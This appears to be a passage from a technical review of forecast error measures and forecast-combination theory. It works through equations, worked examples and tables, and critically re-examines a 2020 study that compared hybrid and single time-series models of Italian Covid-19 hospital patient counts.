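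Counting how often each method wins also ignores the size of the wins. B's advantage on MAE is 1.25 patients, too small to distinguish from chance with four forecasts, while A's advantage on RMSE is more than 11 patients. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) leaves out measures based on how often one method beats another because they ignore the size of the wins. Hewamalage and colleagues see some merit in ranks because no large series can dominate them. They warn, however, that a method can rank first by winning narrowly almost everywhere, even if it fails drastically once.

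### Percentage errors

MAPE is useful mainly because a percentage is easy to understand and allows comparisons between places of different size. It works poorly when counts are low. A forecast of 4 patients when there are 2 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 204 when there are 200 has an error of 2%. Few planners need to distinguish 2 patients from 4, but in a series that includes both a wave and a quiet summer, errors like this on the quiet days can account for most of the MAPE.

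If the outcome is zero, the percentage error is infinite, or undefined when the forecast is zero too. Some software skips those days. Kolassa and colleagues object that this treats a forecast of 1,000 for an outcome of zero as no worse than a forecast of 100. Intensive care counts in a small hospital, or cases early in an outbreak, can easily include zeros.

Perone mentions the problem with zeros and adds that MAPE penalizes forecasts above the outcome more heavily than those below it. For a given outcome, this is only partly right, because if there are 100 patients, forecasts of 80 and 120 both have an error of 20%. The asymmetry appears when the misses are large or when the outcome varies. A forecast that is too low can't have an error above 100%, since the lowest possible forecast is zero, but a forecast that is too high has no such limit. A forecast of half the true number has an error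 of 50%, while a forecast of double the true number has an error of 100%. A model that always forecasts zero patients has a MAPE of 100%, which is better than that of a model that regularly forecasts two and a half times the true number.

In an epidemic, MAPE favours models that are slow to respond to growth over models that overshoot. Suppose one model forecasts 400 patients as cases rise, when there are 800, and another forecasts 800 as cases fall, when there are 400. Both are wrong by 400 patients, but the first has an error of 50% and the second 100%. The first mistake is probably more dangerous for a hospital.

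#### "Highly accurate" forecasts

A widely used rule, which Perone takes from Lewis, classifies forecasts with a MAPE below 10% as highly accurate. All the models in the Italian study met this standard, with MAPEs between about 2% and 4.3%. But these were fitted errors one day ahead, and the standard is very easy to meet for such errors because most of today's hospital patients will still be there tomorrow. If the number of patients grows by 4% a day, a naive forecast, which repeats today's number, is too low by 3.8%. Its error would exceed 10% only if the number grew by more than 11% a day, which means doubling within a week, or fell by more than 9% a day.

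At a two-week horizon, the same naive forecast would be 42% too low. Whether a forecast meets a fixed threshold therefore depends mostly on how smooth the series is and how far ahead the forecast is made. Hewamalage and colleagues note more generally that even a MAPE of 1% cannot be judged high or low without knowing how well a simple benchmark does on the same series.

### What MASE compares with

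MASE has a benchmark built in. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it because percentage errors and several other measures gave infinite or undefined values on ordinary data. Among the measures they tried on three real series, only MASE worked on all of them. The divisor is

$$Q = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|$$

where $T$ is the length of the training data. In the one-step version, $m = 1$ and the benchmark repeats the previous value. In the seasonal version, $m$ is the length of the cycle, so for daily data with a weekly cycle the benchmark repeats the value from seven days earlier.

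The two versions of MASE can give very different values. If a hospital's patient count rises by 20 every day, $Q$ is 20 in the one-step version and 140 in the weekly one, so a model with an MAE of 15 has a MASE of 0.75 in the first and 0.11 in the second. Both values are below 1, but the weekly one makes the model look better than it should, because nobody who had today's count would forecast tomorrow's from last week's.

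The Italian study seems to have scaled MASE by the average change over a week, although Perone prints the one-step formula and concludes, from values far below 1, that all the models did significantly better than a no-change forecast. The divisor of about 1,844 patients is too large for an average one-day change, since it would imply a total movement of more than 430,000 over the 236 days. The number of patients rose to about 29,000 in April, fell below 1,000 in the summer and had climbed back to about 5,000 by mid-October, an average movement of roughly 260 a day, or one seventh of 1,844. Perone had set the seasonal frequency to 7, so the software probably used the weekly version. With the one-step version, ARIMA's MASE for patients with mild symptoms would be about 0.44 instead of 0.063. The model would still fit better than the naive forecast, but with about half its average error instead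 of one sixteenth.

For longer horizons the bias can go the other way. With steady growth of 20 patients a day, a naive forecast is too low by 20 on the first day and by 280 on the fourteenth, an average of 150 over the 14 days. Dividing by a one-step $Q$ of 20 gives the naive forecast a MASE of 7.5. A model with a MASE of 5 would look poor even though its average error is a third lower than the naive forecast's. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a MASE far above 1 is common in such cases because the benchmark error comes from forecasting only one step ahead. One remedy, which they credit to Hyndman and Koehler, is to compute $Q$ at the same horizon as the forecasts. A simpler alternative is to divide the model's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on the same test dates, so that a value below 1 means the model did better.

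MASE is useful when a study covers many series. If one region has 5,000 patients and another has 50, the larger region will dominate an average of their MAEs. Dividing each region's MAE by its own $Q$ puts the errors on a similar scale, so average MASE can rank models differently from average MAE. In a study of a single series, such as one hospital's or one country's, the two measures rank models the same way.

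### Scoring on a log scale

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before measuring the error. Their main argument is that epidemics grow exponentially, so a forecast of the count is really a forecast of the growth rate. Suppose that a ward with 100 patients grows by 8% a day and has 294 after two weeks. A model that assumes 7% is too low by 36, and one that assumes 9% is too high by 40. The two models missed the growth rate by the same amount, but MAE favours the lower one. On the log scale both errors are 0.13. In general, if a model starts from the right count, its log error after $t$ days is

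$$|\log \hat y_t - \log y_t| = t\,|\hat r - r|$$

where $r$ is the true average growth rate, in continuous time, and $\hat r$ is the forecast one.

For small misses, the log error is close to the percentage error, but it is the same for a forecast of half the true count as for a forecast of double. It also avoids MAPE's incentive to forecast low. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes, so the best forecast is the median, which is 1.00 in the lognormal example, compared with 0.78 under MAPE. In the four-date example, if all the forecasts were too low, the average log error is 0.159 for model A and 0.065 for model B. This ranks B ahead of A, as MAPE does, because B's large miss at the highest count gets little weight.

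Changing the scale also changes which errors dominate an average. Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts by seven models of Covid-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations from March 2021 to December 2022. They used the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range of outcomes. On the natural scale, forecasts that kept rising after a peak contributed heavily to the average. On the log scale, those errors mattered less, and failing to predict a rise from low numbers mattered more. The models' ranks on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their overall ranks changed considerably. The hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted models, ranked first on both scales.

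Low counts remain a problem for log scores. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome. A forecast of 3 cases when there is 1 then gets the same penalty as a forecast of about 200 when there are 100. Adding a larger constant gives low counts less weight but moves the scores back towards the natural scale. They recommend using log scores alongside scores on the natural scale, which is sensible for hospitals. Log scores better test whether a model has captured an epidemic's growth, but hospitals also need to know the absolute error, because a shortage of 80 beds is equally serious whether it affects 10% of patients or 40%.

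### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021) compared average ranks and found only small discrepancies between measures, particularly those of the same type. The European results show that the discrepancies can be larger when counts range from a handful to many thousands, as they do over an epidemic. A hybrid that wins on all four measures has much less than four times the evidence that a win on one would provide, because all four summarise the same errors.

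Hewamalage and colleagues recommend MAE or RMSE when the series are on the same scale, always alongside a simple benchmark and with other measures as a check. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) advises forecasters to work out first whether the decision requires the mean, the median or some other quantity, then choose the error measure which that quantity minimizes on average, and only then fit models.

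All four measures may be unsuitable for planning hospital beds. If a missing bed is much worse than an empty one, a planner needs a number that the outcome will probably not exceed. In the lognormal example, a hospital that wants a 90% chance of having enough beds needs 1,900, almost twice the median forecast. Researchers comparing models for that purpose need a measure that evaluates forecasts of the 90th percentile, such as the quantile loss that Rostami-Tabar suggests for stock decisions.

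## Theory: when an average must, can and cannot beat its parts

On all four common measures, a hybrid that averages its components' forecasts with equal weights must score at least as well as the components do on average, whatever the models and data. Whether it also beats its best component depends on how similar the components are in accuracy and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### What averaging guarantees

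Because the weights add up to 1, the hybrid's error on any date is the weighted average of the components' errors. If component $k$ has the error $e_k$ and the weight $w_k$, then

$$\Big|\sum_k w_k e_k\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k w_k\,|e_k|$$

The two sides are equal when all the errors have the same sign. When some are positive and others negative, they partly cancel and the left side is smaller. Averaging both sides over the test dates proves the result for MAE. Dividing each error by the outcome first proves it for MAPE, and dividing by the naive forecast's error proves it for MASE. The result also holds for RMSE, because RMSE is proportional to the length of the vector of errors, and the length of an average of vectors never exceeds the average of their lengths. Mathematicians call measures with this property convex in the forecast.

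Suppose three components have MAEs of 30, 40 and 80 patients. Their equal average must have an MAE of at most 50, the mean of the three, on the same dates, so it must beat the worst component. It may or may not beat the other two. Errors cancel on at least a few dates in most tests, so an equal average will nearly always have a somewhat lower MAE than the mean of its components' MAEs. A study that reports only this has confirmed a mathematical inequality, and would need further evidence to claim that the average beats the best component.

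For squared errors, the size of the gain is known exactly. With $K$ equally weighted components and $\bar y$ as their average forecast,

$$(\bar y - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\hat y_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\hat y_k - \bar y)^2$$

The last term measures how much the components disagree. If they forecast 990, 1,000 and 1,010 patients and the outcome is 1,100, their average squared error is 10,067 and the hybrid's squared error is 10,000. Averaging models that nearly agree barely reduces the error, however large it is.

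With fixed but unequal weights, a hybrid's score is guaranteed only to be no worse than the weighted average of its components' scores. A hybrid that gives a weight of 0.9 to a model with an RMSE of 100 and 0.1 to one with an RMSE of 50 could have an RMSE of up to 95, well above their plain average of 75. Weights based on fitted errors can favour the worse model in this way. If the weights change from date to date, the hybrid can do worse than even its worst component, because the weights may repeatedly favour whichever model is about to forecast badly.

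The guarantee also fails for errors on a log scale. Suppose the outcome is 100 patients on each of two dates. Model A forecasts 100 and then 400, while model B forecasts 400 and then 100, so each has an average log error of 0.69. The average of the two forecasts is 250 on both dates, with a log error of 0.92, so the hybrid is worse than either model. Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts instead restores the guarantee. In this example, it gives a forecast of 200 on both dates, with a log error of 0.69.

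### When an equal average beats the better model

Take two unbiased forecasts. The better one has an error standard deviation of $\sigma$, the weaker one has $r\sigma$ with $r \ge 1$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of their equal average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + r^2 + 2\rho r)}{4}$$

The average beats the better model when this is below $\sigma^2$, which means $r^2 + 2\rho r - 3 < 0$. Solving for $r$ gives

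$$r < -\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + 3}$$

If the two models are equally accurate, $r = 1$ and the average has an RMSE of $\sigma\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, so it beats both unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

| Error correlation ρ | The average beats the better model if r is below | Fall in RMSE if both are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 5.1% |
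| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.3% |

If two models' errors are uncorrelated, their average can beat the better model even when the other model's errors are 70% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the average is worse than the better model if the other's errors are just 6% larger, and averaging can reduce RMSE by at most 2.5%. For a hospital whose forecasts typically miss by 50 patients, that reduction is about one patient.

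The formulas also work for biased forecasts if RMSEs replace the standard deviations and $\rho$ is the average product of the two errors divided by the product of the RMSEs. A shared bias then pushes $\rho$ towards 1.

Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, extends the calculation to $N$ models. The error variance of an equal average is

$$\sigma_N^2 = \frac{1}{N}\,\bar V + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar C$$

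where $\bar V$ is the average of the components' error variances and $\bar C$ is the average covariance between their errors. As $N$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second remains. If equally accurate models all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, combining three of them reduces RMSE by 3.4%, and combining any number can never reduce it by more than 5.1%. Käso also derives a sufficient condition for beating the best component. When no correlation is negative, it is enough that the average correlation is below

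$$\frac{N\,\sigma_{\min}^2/\sigma_{\max}^2 - 1}{N-1}$$

For three models whose largest RMSE is 20% above the smallest, this limit on the correlation is 0.54. An average can also beat the best model at higher correlations, because the limit is calculated for the worst case, in which all the models are as inaccurate as the weakest.

Adding a near-duplicate of a model already in a hybrid can make the hybrid slightly worse. Suppose that ARIMA, ETS and NNAR are equally accurate, that ARIMA's and ETS's errors have a correlation of 0.95, and that NNAR's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each. Averaging ARIMA and NNAR gives an RMSE 13.4% lower than that of any single model. Adding ETS at equal weight shrinks this reduction to 12.4%, because the two similar models now make up two thirds of the forecast.

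#### The best component in hindsight

The "best component" can mean either the model that a forecaster would have chosen beforehand from past performance or the one that turned out to be most accurate on the test dates. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that empirical studies have frequently found combinations to be better on average than the model that looked best beforehand. That comparison is the relevant one for a planner, who has to choose in advance. Beating the model that turned out best is harder, partly because luck helps determine which model that is.

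A hybrid can also win by luck. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated series from a known process and compared the ideal forecast, which used that process, with the average of two inferior forecasts. Although the average could not truly be better, it had the lower mean squared error in over 40% of the simulations when there were only five test values. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard significance test, found a significant difference in fewer than 4%. A hybrid's narrow win over a handful of dates is therefore very weak evidence that it forecasts better.

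### When the weaker model should get no weight

Equal weights are seldom ideal if one model is clearly better. Bates and Granger's rule for uncorrelated errors has a general version, in which the weight on the weaker model that minimises the error variance is

$$w_{\text{weaker}} = \frac{1 - \rho r}{1 + r^2 - 2\rho r}$$

and the better model gets the rest. If the models are equally accurate, each gets one half whatever the correlation, as the lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out. The weaker model's weight falls to zero when $\rho = 1/r$. Above that correlation it is negative, a condition that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, state in the equivalent form of the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

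In an earlier example, ARIMA had an RMSE of 50 patients and NNAR had 100, so $r = 2$. The table shows the RMSE of three combinations if both forecasts are unbiased.

| Weights | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 55.9 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| Inverse squared RMSE (0.8 and 0.2) | 44.7 | 52.9 | 57.3 |
| Optimal | 44.7 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| Optimal weight on NNAR | 0.2 | 0 | −0.33 |

At a correlation of 0.5, NNAR should get no weight, and both of the usual schemes are worse than ARIMA alone. At 0.8 the optimal combination beats ARIMA, but only by giving NNAR a negative weight. If ARIMA forecasts 900 patients and NNAR forecasts 1,250, the combination forecasts 783, below both. This works because NNAR exaggerates ARIMA's errors, so the gap between the two forecasts indicates which way ARIMA is wrong. Few planners would rely on such a forecast, since it depends entirely on the correlation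 staying at 0.8. Hybrids with non-negative weights cannot produce it.

No combination can help when the better model's errors come only from events nobody could have predicted and the weaker model makes the same errors plus independent mistakes of its own. The correlation between their errors is then exactly $1/r$, so the best weight on the weaker model is zero. Chan and Pauwels build their theory on this case and conclude that a combination cannot beat the best model. Their assumption is too strong for most hybrids, because an ARIMA model fitted to a short series makes avoidable mistakes, and NNAR may avoid some of them.

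### Forecasts on the same side of the outcome

Two forecasts bracket the outcome if one is too high and the other too low. Their errors then partly cancel in an equal average. Without bracketing, the absolute error of the average is the mean of the two absolute errors, which cannot be below the smaller one. Even with bracketing, the average beats the closer forecast on that date only if the larger miss is less than three times the smaller one. If the outcome is 1,000, forecasts of 980 and 1,050 average 1,015, which is closer than either, but forecasts of 980 and 1,100 average 1,040, which is further off than 980.

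An average can improve RMSE without bracketing, even when both models err in the same direction. Suppose model A is too high by 10 patients on one date and 50 on the next, while model B is too high by 50 and then 10. Their average is too high by 30 on both dates. The MAE stays at 30, but the RMSE falls from 36 to 30 because RMSE penalizes large errors more heavily and the average has no error of 50. A hybrid that beats its best component on RMSE but only ties with it on MAE may therefore have evened out the sizes of the errors without any positive and negative errors cancelling.

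Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) write in *Forecast combinations* that bracketing is desirable but rare in practice, because the component models usually have overlapping information and use similar methods. If two models' errors are unbiased and jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the chance of bracketing is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This is 50% for uncorrelated errors, 33% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at 0.9.

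Near an epidemic's peak, bracketing may disappear. Suppose a hospital has 800 patients, the number has been rising by 20 a day, and three models forecast the number a week ahead. ARIMA continues the straight line, ETS damps the trend, and NNAR forecasts slightly faster growth.

| | Forecast | Error if growth continues to 920 | Error if the number peaks and falls to 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 940 | +20 | +160 |
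| ETS | 895 | −25 | +115 |
| NNAR | 970 | +50 | +190 |
| Equal average | 935 | +15 | +155 |

If growth continues, the three forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome and the hybrid beats all its components. If the epidemic peaks, the same forecasts are all too high, and the hybrid's error of 155 is the average of theirs. The hybrid is still better than ARIMA or NNAR at the peak, which matters to a hospital that might have chosen one of those. But the hospital needs 155 fewer beds than the hybrid forecast, and no weighted average with non-negative weights could have reduced that error below 115. Averaging hybrids will therefore tend to look better in a test period of steady growth than in one that contains a peak.

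### The case for independent errors in disease forecasting

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) argues that modellers and the agencies that combine their forecasts should look for models with independent errors instead of judging each model only by its own accuracy. Dudley and Eisenberg calculated the correlations between the errors of models that had forecast weekly Covid-19 cases for the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams. The average correlation was about 0.60. It was 0.82 within groups when they sorted the models into three groups of similar ones, and 0.91 with four groups, so the ensemble of dozens of models contained only a few distinct kinds of forecast.

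Their numerical example overstates how much averaging independent errors would help. They take 28 unbiased models, each with an MAE equal to 95% of a naive forecast's, and divide 0.95 by 28 to get about 3% for the average. But averaging divides the variance by 28, so it divides the MAE by only about $\sqrt{28}$, or 5.3, which gives 18%. That would still be a huge improvement, and their argument still holds. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.6, averaging 28 equally accurate models would give an error of about 78% of a single model's. The median model at the hub had an MAE of 87% of the naive forecast's, which would imply 68% for the ensemble. The actual figure was 66%, but the comparison is rough because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the MAEs from forecasts of deaths.

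The formula for two models shows why a less accurate model can be the better partner. Adding an equally accurate model with an error correlation of 0.9 reduces RMSE by 2.5%, while adding one whose errors are 30% larger but have a correlation of only 0.2 reduces it by 10%. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that modellers could train their models to avoid the ensemble's existing errors, and that agencies could combine similar models with one another before combining the groups. In the hybrid with near-duplicate ARIMA and ETS models, grouping them would give those two a weight of one quarter each and NNAR one half, reducing RMSE by 13.8%, compared with 12.4% for equal weights.

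Grouping can only make better use of existing independence. To get more independence, forecasters probably need inputs beyond the count itself, but Dudley and Eisenberg note that only a few teams used any, such as mobility, wastewater or internet searches. They also acknowledge that correlations can change over time and that averaging cannot remove a bias that every model shares.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal weights

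With the true error variances and correlations, optimal weights could never do worse than equal weights or than the best component. In practice forecasters have to estimate them, and equal weights often do better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed it to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues then showed in theory what this error does. If the estimated weight $w$ is independent of the two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the combination's error variance increases by

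$$\text{var}(w)\;\text{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

Estimating the weight adds noise, because the combination shifts between the two forecasts as the estimate varies. If the estimated weight and the forecasts are related, as they usually are when both come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even though neither forecast is.

Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series one million times for each of many settings and estimated the weights from 30 observations. They gave both forecasting models their true coefficients so that only the weights were uncertain. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights generally produced an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. Weights that ignored the correlation between the forecasts' errors were hardly worse than equal ones, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to leave it out. The inverse-error weights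 in the forecastHybrid package also ignore the correlation, so estimating them should add less error.

In the setting where the two forecasts differed most in accuracy, estimated optimal weights gave an error variance about 15% lower than equal weights did. The weaker forecast's errors there were about 1.5 times as large as the better one's, and their correlation was 0.47. The equal average was less accurate than the better forecast, as expected from the limit on $r$. The estimated optimal combination had an error variance only about 1% below that of the better forecast, and the weights that ignored correlation did no better than that forecast. Most of the benefit of estimating weights therefore came from recovering the accuracy that the equal average lost by giving the weaker forecast too much weight.

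Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare the error added by estimating weights with the error that optimal weights could remove. Under favourable conditions, estimating weights for $m$ models from $T$ past errors raises the optimal combination's error variance by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$. For two models and 30 errors, this is 3.3%, in line with the simulations. If a forecaster has 14 daily errors for each of two equally accurate models, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, equal weights reduce the variance by 5%. Estimating the weights adds back almost 7%, which makes the combination worse than either model alone. The actual increase would be larger, since consecutive daily errors in an epidemic are not independent.

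Elliott and Liao also compared equal weights with estimated optimal weights, using forecasts of US economic growth from 6,648 sets of three professional forecasters. On the data used to estimate the weights, the optimal weights always had the lower error, as they must. On new data, equal weights did better in about half of the sets. Elliott and Liao find that the possible gains are often small when the forecasters are similar in accuracy and their errors are positively correlated. Where equal weights lose most, dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest works best.

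*The Simulacrum* (2026) tests combinations of ARIMA and ETS forecasts, using versions of both models that a neural network estimates. A trained combination beat each model on almost every dataset in a large public archive, but it beat a plain average of the same two forecasts in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Most of the benefit seems to have come from combining the forecasts rather than from training the combination.

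*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that in large samples, error in estimating the component models matters far more than error in estimating the weights, and can hide large differences between weighting schemes from statistical tests. This contradicts the theory of Claeskens and colleagues, who attribute the puzzle to estimating the weights. But epidemic samples are usually so small that error in the weights is hard to dismiss. Both accounts suggest that when a paper reports a small advantage for its own weighting scheme, the result is probably weak evidence that the scheme is better.

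Changing conditions are another explanation, and a plausible one for epidemics. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that earlier work had shown that methods which aim for optimal weights can lose to a simple average when all the component models are wrong and the data change abruptly. In the hospital example, the most accurate component was the straight-line ARIMA forecast during growth and the damped ETS forecast at the peak. Weights estimated during growth would have favoured ARIMA just before ETS became more accurate. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) similarly found that trained ensembles of Covid-19 forecasts were less accurate when the skill of their components varied from week to week.

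### What carries over to residual hybrids

The convexity guarantee does not apply to a residual hybrid, because the hybrid is not a weighted average of competing forecasts. It can be worse than both its linear component and a separate network trained on the original series. Most evidence on forecast combinations also concerns averages. Wang and colleagues, for instance, limit their review to forecasts from "separate and non-interfering models", which excludes a network trained on another model's errors.

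Correlation still decides whether the hybrid improves on the linear model, but here it has to be high. The network's corrections reduce the mean squared error only if their correlation with the linear model's true errors exceeds

$$\frac{\text{RMS size of the corrections}}{2 \times \text{RMSE of the linear model}}$$

where RMS is the root mean square, and the correlation is again an average product divided by the two sizes. If the linear model has an RMSE of 50 patients and the corrections have an RMS size of 20, the correlation must be above 0.2. Larger corrections need to be more accurate.

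Forecasters can recover part of the guarantee by adding only a fraction $\lambda$ of the correction:

$$\hat L + \lambda \hat r = (1-\lambda)\,\hat L + \lambda\,(\hat L + \hat r)$$

This is a weighted average of the linear forecast and the full residual hybrid, so it is never worse than the worse of the two. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the required correlation halves, to 0.1 in the example. The best fraction is the average product of the corrections and the true errors, divided by the average squared correction. It is zero if the corrections are unrelated to the errors. Estimating it from a short series has the same drawback as estimating any other weight.

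## Comparisons on the data the models were fitted to: Italian hospital patients in 2020

A hybrid that weights its component models equally cannot have a larger error than the worst of them, in either fitting or forecasting. It will therefore win some comparisons with its components whatever the data. Perone's case for hybrids rests mainly on a count of such wins among models of Italian hospital patients, and the errors compared appear to come from the same data used to fit the models.

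### The study and its main result

The data are 236 daily counts, from 21 February to 13 October 2020, for each of two groups of Covid-19 patients. One group was in intensive care. The other, labelled "hospitalised patients with symptoms" in the official data definitions (*dpc_covid19_ita*), was on ordinary wards. Perone describes this second group as patients with mild symptoms, but many were probably quite ill. Both series peaked in early April, fell until mid-August and were rising quickly when the data ended.

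Perone fitted ARIMA, ETS, NNAR and TBATS to each series and then averaged them with equal weights in every possible combination, which gives 11 averaging hybrids (six pairs, four triples and one of all four). The table shows the published errors on three of the study's four measures, leaving out MASE. Each hybrid is named by the initials of its components.

| Model | Mild: MAE | Mild: MAPE | Mild: RMSE | Intensive care: MAE | Intensive care: MAPE | Intensive care: RMSE |
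|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 116.3 | 2.61 | 204.8 | 12.58 | 3.54 | 21.17 |
| ETS | 121.7 | 4.32 | 219.7 | 13.38 | 3.59 | 22.82 |
| NNAR | 111.0 | 1.98 | 195.4 | 11.63 | 2.81 | 19.29 |
| TBATS | 115.4 | 2.83 | 204.3 | 14.23 | 3.58 | 24.21 |
| A–E | 115.1 | 3.40 | 207.1 | 12.54 | 3.47 | 21.55 |
| A–N | 105.4 | 2.16 | 184.4 | 11.49 | 3.04 | 18.75 |
| A–T | 113.5 | 2.66 | 200.8 | 12.86 | 3.49 | 21.95 |
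| E–N | 107.4 | 2.12 | 191.0 | 11.90 | 3.06 | 19.55 |
| E–T | 114.7 | 3.46 | 204.6 | 13.38 | 3.54 | 22.96 |
| N–T | 104.8 | 2.10 | 183.9 | 11.99 | 2.98 | 19.70 |
| A–E–N | 108.7 | 2.14 | 193.7 | 11.89 | 3.06 | 19.85 |
| A–E–T | 113.0 | 3.14 | 202.3 | 12.49 | 3.36 | 21.40 |
| A–N–T | 106.7 | 2.13 | 189.0 | 12.00 | 3.01 | 19.98 |
| E–N–T | 108.3 | 2.08 | 192.8 | 12.38 | 3.04 | 20.76 |
| A–E–N–T | 108.8 | 2.11 | 194.2 | 12.19 | 3.03 | 20.54 |

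Comparing each hybrid with each of its components on four measures gives 112 comparisons per series. The hybrid did better in 98 of them (87.5%) for patients with mild symptoms and in 81 (72.3%) for intensive care. Perone describes the hybrids in the abstract as "significantly outperforming" the single models, but reports no test of whether the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Some of the differences are very small. The best hybrid for mild patients, NNAR–TBATS, had an MAE about 6 patients below that of NNAR alone. The best hybrid for intensive care, ARIMA–NNAR, had an MAE 0.14 patients below that of NNAR.

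### Evidence that the errors are fitted errors

Perone fitted the models to all 236 days and describes no period held back for testing. The paper introduces the four measures as a test of "overall goodness-of-fit". Its tables list them beside the correlation between each day's error and the previous day's, a routine check on fitted errors. Later data appear only in graphs, so readers have to compare them with the forecasts by eye.

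The published errors also appear to be fitted errors. An earlier preprint of the study, Perone (2020), *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR and hybrid models*, did not include TBATS. Its ETS model for mild patients has the same AICc as the published one, 3,846.92, and a residual standard deviation of 222.04 patients. The published RMSE for ETS is 219.67. Squaring this, multiplying by 236 days, dividing by 231 (the number of days minus the model's five estimated parameters) and taking the square root gives 222.04. The same calculation for intensive care turns the published 22.82 into 23.01, which also matches the preprint. Software calculates a residual standard deviation from fitted errors, so the published ETS errors must be fitted errors over the whole series. The other rows of the same tables probably are too.

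The tables therefore compare how closely each model followed the past, one day ahead, with no penalty for NNAR's many extra parameters.

### A recount of the wins

The paper doesn't report the following counts, but anyone can reproduce them from its tables. Each series has 112 comparisons between a hybrid and one of its components. In 44 of them, one for each of the 11 hybrids on each of the four measures, the component is the hybrid's worst. If the errors cover the same dates, the hybrid is guaranteed not to do worse in these comparisons, and hybrids did win all 44. The 28 comparisons on MASE repeat the 28 on MAE. Excluding MASE and the comparisons against the worst component leaves 51 in each series. Hybrids won 37 of these (73%) for mild patients and 27 (53%) for intensive care.

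The stricter test is whether each hybrid beat its best component.

| | MAE | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Intensive care | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

For patients with mild illness, the hybrids fitted better than any of their components on MAE and usually on RMSE, but no hybrid matched its best component on MAPE. For intensive care patients, most hybrids fitted worse than their best component on every measure. The single NNAR model had the lowest MAPE of all 15 models in both series.

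The intensive care result depends heavily on NNAR. Perone notes that 25 of the hybrids' 31 losses there were to NNAR. The seven hybrids that contain NNAR were each compared with it on four measures, and they won only three of those 28 comparisons. ARIMA–NNAR had all three wins, two of them on MAE and its duplicate, MASE.

In a footnote, Perone argues that this does not change what the results mean, because the hybrids' errors were generally less autocorrelated than NNAR's. The evidence is the Ljung–Box test, in which a low p-value indicates that a model's errors are related to its earlier errors. For intensive care, the test on errors up to ten days apart gave a p-value of 0.001 for NNAR and 0.23 for ARIMA–NNAR. But ETS–NNAR and NNAR–TBATS also had p-values below 0.01, and ARIMA alone had 0.74, higher than any hybrid, so plain ARIMA would be the best model by this standard. Autocorrelation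 is a reason to look for a better model, but it does not make NNAR's measured errors larger.

Correlations between the models' errors help explain which averages improved on single models. The correlation for two models can be calculated from their RMSEs and the RMSE of their equal average. Across the two series, it is between 0.86 and 0.93 for pairs drawn from ARIMA, ETS and TBATS, and between 0.64 and 0.72 for pairs that include NNAR. Averaging could therefore reduce error only a little in the first group. For mild patients, the correlation between ARIMA and ETS was 0.90, so their average could have a lower RMSE than ARIMA only if ETS's RMSE was less than about 5% larger than ARIMA's. ETS's RMSE was 7% larger, so the average was less accurate than ARIMA alone.

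Pairs that included NNAR gained more, but some of this gain may arise only because the errors were measured on the data used for fitting. If the network fitted part of the random variation in the series, its errors on that data will be less like those of models that could not fit that variation. The models' errors in forecasting new data could be much more strongly correlated.

### The week that NNAR cannot fit

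NNAR needs the previous seven values as inputs, so it has no fitted values for the first seven days. The software normally leaves those days out of the average error for NNAR and for any hybrid that contains it. ARIMA, ETS and TBATS have fitted values for all 236 days. If Perone used the standard calculation, which the paper does not specify, the tables compare errors averaged over different dates.

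NNAR's MAPE leaves out the first seven days, which could make a large difference because patient numbers were lowest then and a small miss was a large percentage. For mild patients, ARIMA's daily percentage errors add up to about 617 points (a MAPE of 2.61% over 236 days), and NNAR's add up to about 452 (1.98% over 229 days). If ARIMA's errors in the first seven days averaged more than 23%, ARIMA would have had the lower MAPE on the dates the models share. For intensive care, the threshold is about 28%.

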